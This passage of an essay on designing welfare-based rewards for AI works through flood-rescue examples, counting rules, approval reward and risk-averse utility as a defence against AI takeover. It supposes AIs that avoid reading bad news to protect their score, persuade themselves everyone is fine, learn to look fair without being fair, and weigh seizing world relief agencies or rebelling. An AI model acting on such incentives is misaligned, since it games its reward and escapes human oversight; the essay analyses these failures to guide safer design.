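An AI could increase its reward by not thinking about suffering, or by dwelling on happy people, because its reward depends on what it is thinking about.

Designers could instead base the reward on changes in the AI's whole record of people's welfare, regardless of whom it is thinking about. Rescuing the woman would earn 14 points once, and thinking about her afterwards would earn nothing more, whereas under the earlier rule 10,000 such thoughts could earn 40,000 points. Ignoring her while she was on the roof would not help either, because her entry would stay at −9. Yoshida and Man's simulated agents had a simple version of this, because a hungry Partner counted whether or not the Possessor could see it.

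If the AI learns of the flood from a report, its record gains 10,000 people at −4, and the total falls by 40,000. An AI that foresaw this would score higher by not opening the report. To remove this incentive, the designers have to correct the earlier total too, since those people were already homeless before the AI heard about them. Reading the report then does not lower the score, and the AI can earn 90,000 points by housing them.

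None of this stops an AI from persuading itself that everyone is fine, which would appear in the record as an improvement. The design therefore also needs to keep belief separate from reward, and without that separation it might be worse than the one it replaced.

### Choosing who counts

Every method that adds up people needs a rule for whom to count. An AI that relied on crude detectors for faces and voices, like those in Byrnes's account of the brain, might count a doll or a cartoon character and miss a refugee who appears only as a name on a list. It could then raise its total by making cheerful dolls. A better rule would be to consider all the evidence that someone exists and can feel, which a capable AI should be able to do.

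Evidence does not settle whose welfare an AI should count. Askell and colleagues include the "Welfare of animals and of all sentient beings" among the values they want Claude to weigh, without assigning it a weight. Once the AI multiplies by the number affected, that weight can determine whom it helps first. Suppose the flood also threatens 50,000 hens, and each would gain as much from help as a displaced person on the AI's scale. If a hen counts for a tenth of a person, the hens are equivalent to 5,000 people, so the AI should house the 10,000 displaced people first. At half a person per hen, they are equivalent to 25,000 people and should come first. This choice did not arise under the single-thought reward, which made a flock no more important than whichever bird came to mind.

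### Approval Reward

Designers could also leave Sympathy Reward as it is and balance it with Approval Reward, which people can get just by imagining that someone admires them. Byrnes thinks that the wish for credit, the fear of blame, respect for norms and pride in one's own conduct all come from this drive. It can work without an audience. People sometimes stand by a principle that everyone around them despises, and they may care how someone they admire would judge them, even a fictional character.

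An AI with this drive could take pride in treating people impartially. In the flood, a single-thought reward gave 11.2 points for rescuing the woman and 2.7 for housing the 10,000, so the AI would choose to house the 10,000 if pride in doing so added more than 8.5 points. But a fixed bonus can correct this choice without making the AI any more sensitive to the difference between 10,000 and 20,000 people.

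The result also depends on whose approval the AI cares about. Human audiences would probably applaud the dramatic rescue from the roof, and Approval Reward would then strengthen the original distortion. An AI that wants approval may also learn to look fair without being fair, much as language models learn to agree with their users. The drive for approval seems more useful as a restraint. Byrnes wants an AI that cares about the long-term future but also has principles it takes pride in, as some people do.

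### When the AI counts too well

An AI that correctly added up everyone's needs could treat the person in front of it badly. The needs of someone in distress who asks it for help will nearly always count for less than some larger problem elsewhere. The same is true of a doctor's patients, yet few people would want a doctor who left in the middle of an appointment to raise money for malaria nets, partly because nobody could rely on such a doctor. Designers could confine the counting to decisions about shared resources, such as an aid budget, and give the AI ordinary duties to the people it serves. They could also set aside part of its time for whoever is present. Reserving 20 of every 100 hours in this way would limit the loss to about a fifth of what the AI could do for larger groups.

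A more serious danger is the single-minded maximising that Byrnes fears. A reward that grows with every person helped would strengthen the AI's wish for more pleasure in the world, and might also lead it to take enormous risks. Suppose the AI sees a 1% chance of seizing control of the world's relief agencies and using them to help eight billion people by one point each. The expected gain is 80 million points, compared with 90,000 for housing the flood victims.

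William MacAskill and Elliott Thornley propose a general defence in *Risk-Averse AIs*, which is to train AIs to prefer a modest gain that is certain to a gamble on a huge one. Their case does not require the AI to have good values. Imagine an AI that values money by the rule

u(x) = 1 − exp(−x ÷ 1,000),

where x is in dollars and the 1,000 is an invented figure. A certain $700 is worth 0.503 to it. An even chance of owning everything on Earth is worth at most 0.5, because u never exceeds 1. The AI would therefore rather work honestly for $700 than attempt a takeover with a 50% chance of success. If the takeover were 99% likely to succeed, about $4,600 would still be enough to buy its cooperation.

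The AI has to believe that it will receive the payment. If it expects a more reckless AI, built by a rival company, to destroy everyone first, a promise of money next year is worth little. A cautious AI could then even favour rebellion, if it thought that taking control was the safest way to prevent the catastrophe.

This kind of caution is easy to confuse with caring less about each additional person, because a flattening curve can describe either. The two differ when no risk is involved. Suppose an agent has ten truckloads of supplies, and each truckload will certainly save ten people in camp A or six in camp B. The table uses the logarithmic rule, log₂(n + 1).

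| How the agent scores a plan | Trucks to A | Trucks to B | People saved |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Number saved in both camps | 10 | 0 | 100 |
| Logarithm of the number saved in both camps | 10 | 0 | 100 |
| Logarithm for each camp, then added | 5 | 5 | 80 |

An agent that applies the curve to the overall total always saves as many people as it can when it knows the outcome. The curve affects its choices only when it must choose between gambles. An agent that applies the curve to each camp separately values each additional person in camp A less than the one before, so 20 more people die. Caution does not justify sending something to both camps, though fairness may.

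Applying the curve to the overall total still has a drawback, because an agent that follows the logarithmic rule will save 100 people for certain rather than take a one-in-three chance of saving a million. Designers could avoid this by applying the curve only to what the AI gains for itself, such as money, and counting other people in full. But counting other people in full is what gives an AI a reason to seize the relief agencies for their benefit.

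Limiting what the AI is allowed to do may be better than relying on the shape of the curve that relates value to the number of people. Askell and colleagues take this approach by asking Claude to put human oversight above its other ethical values for now, even if its values are flawed and even if it is confident in its reasoning. That priority would cover an AI that had made a mistake in how it counts people.
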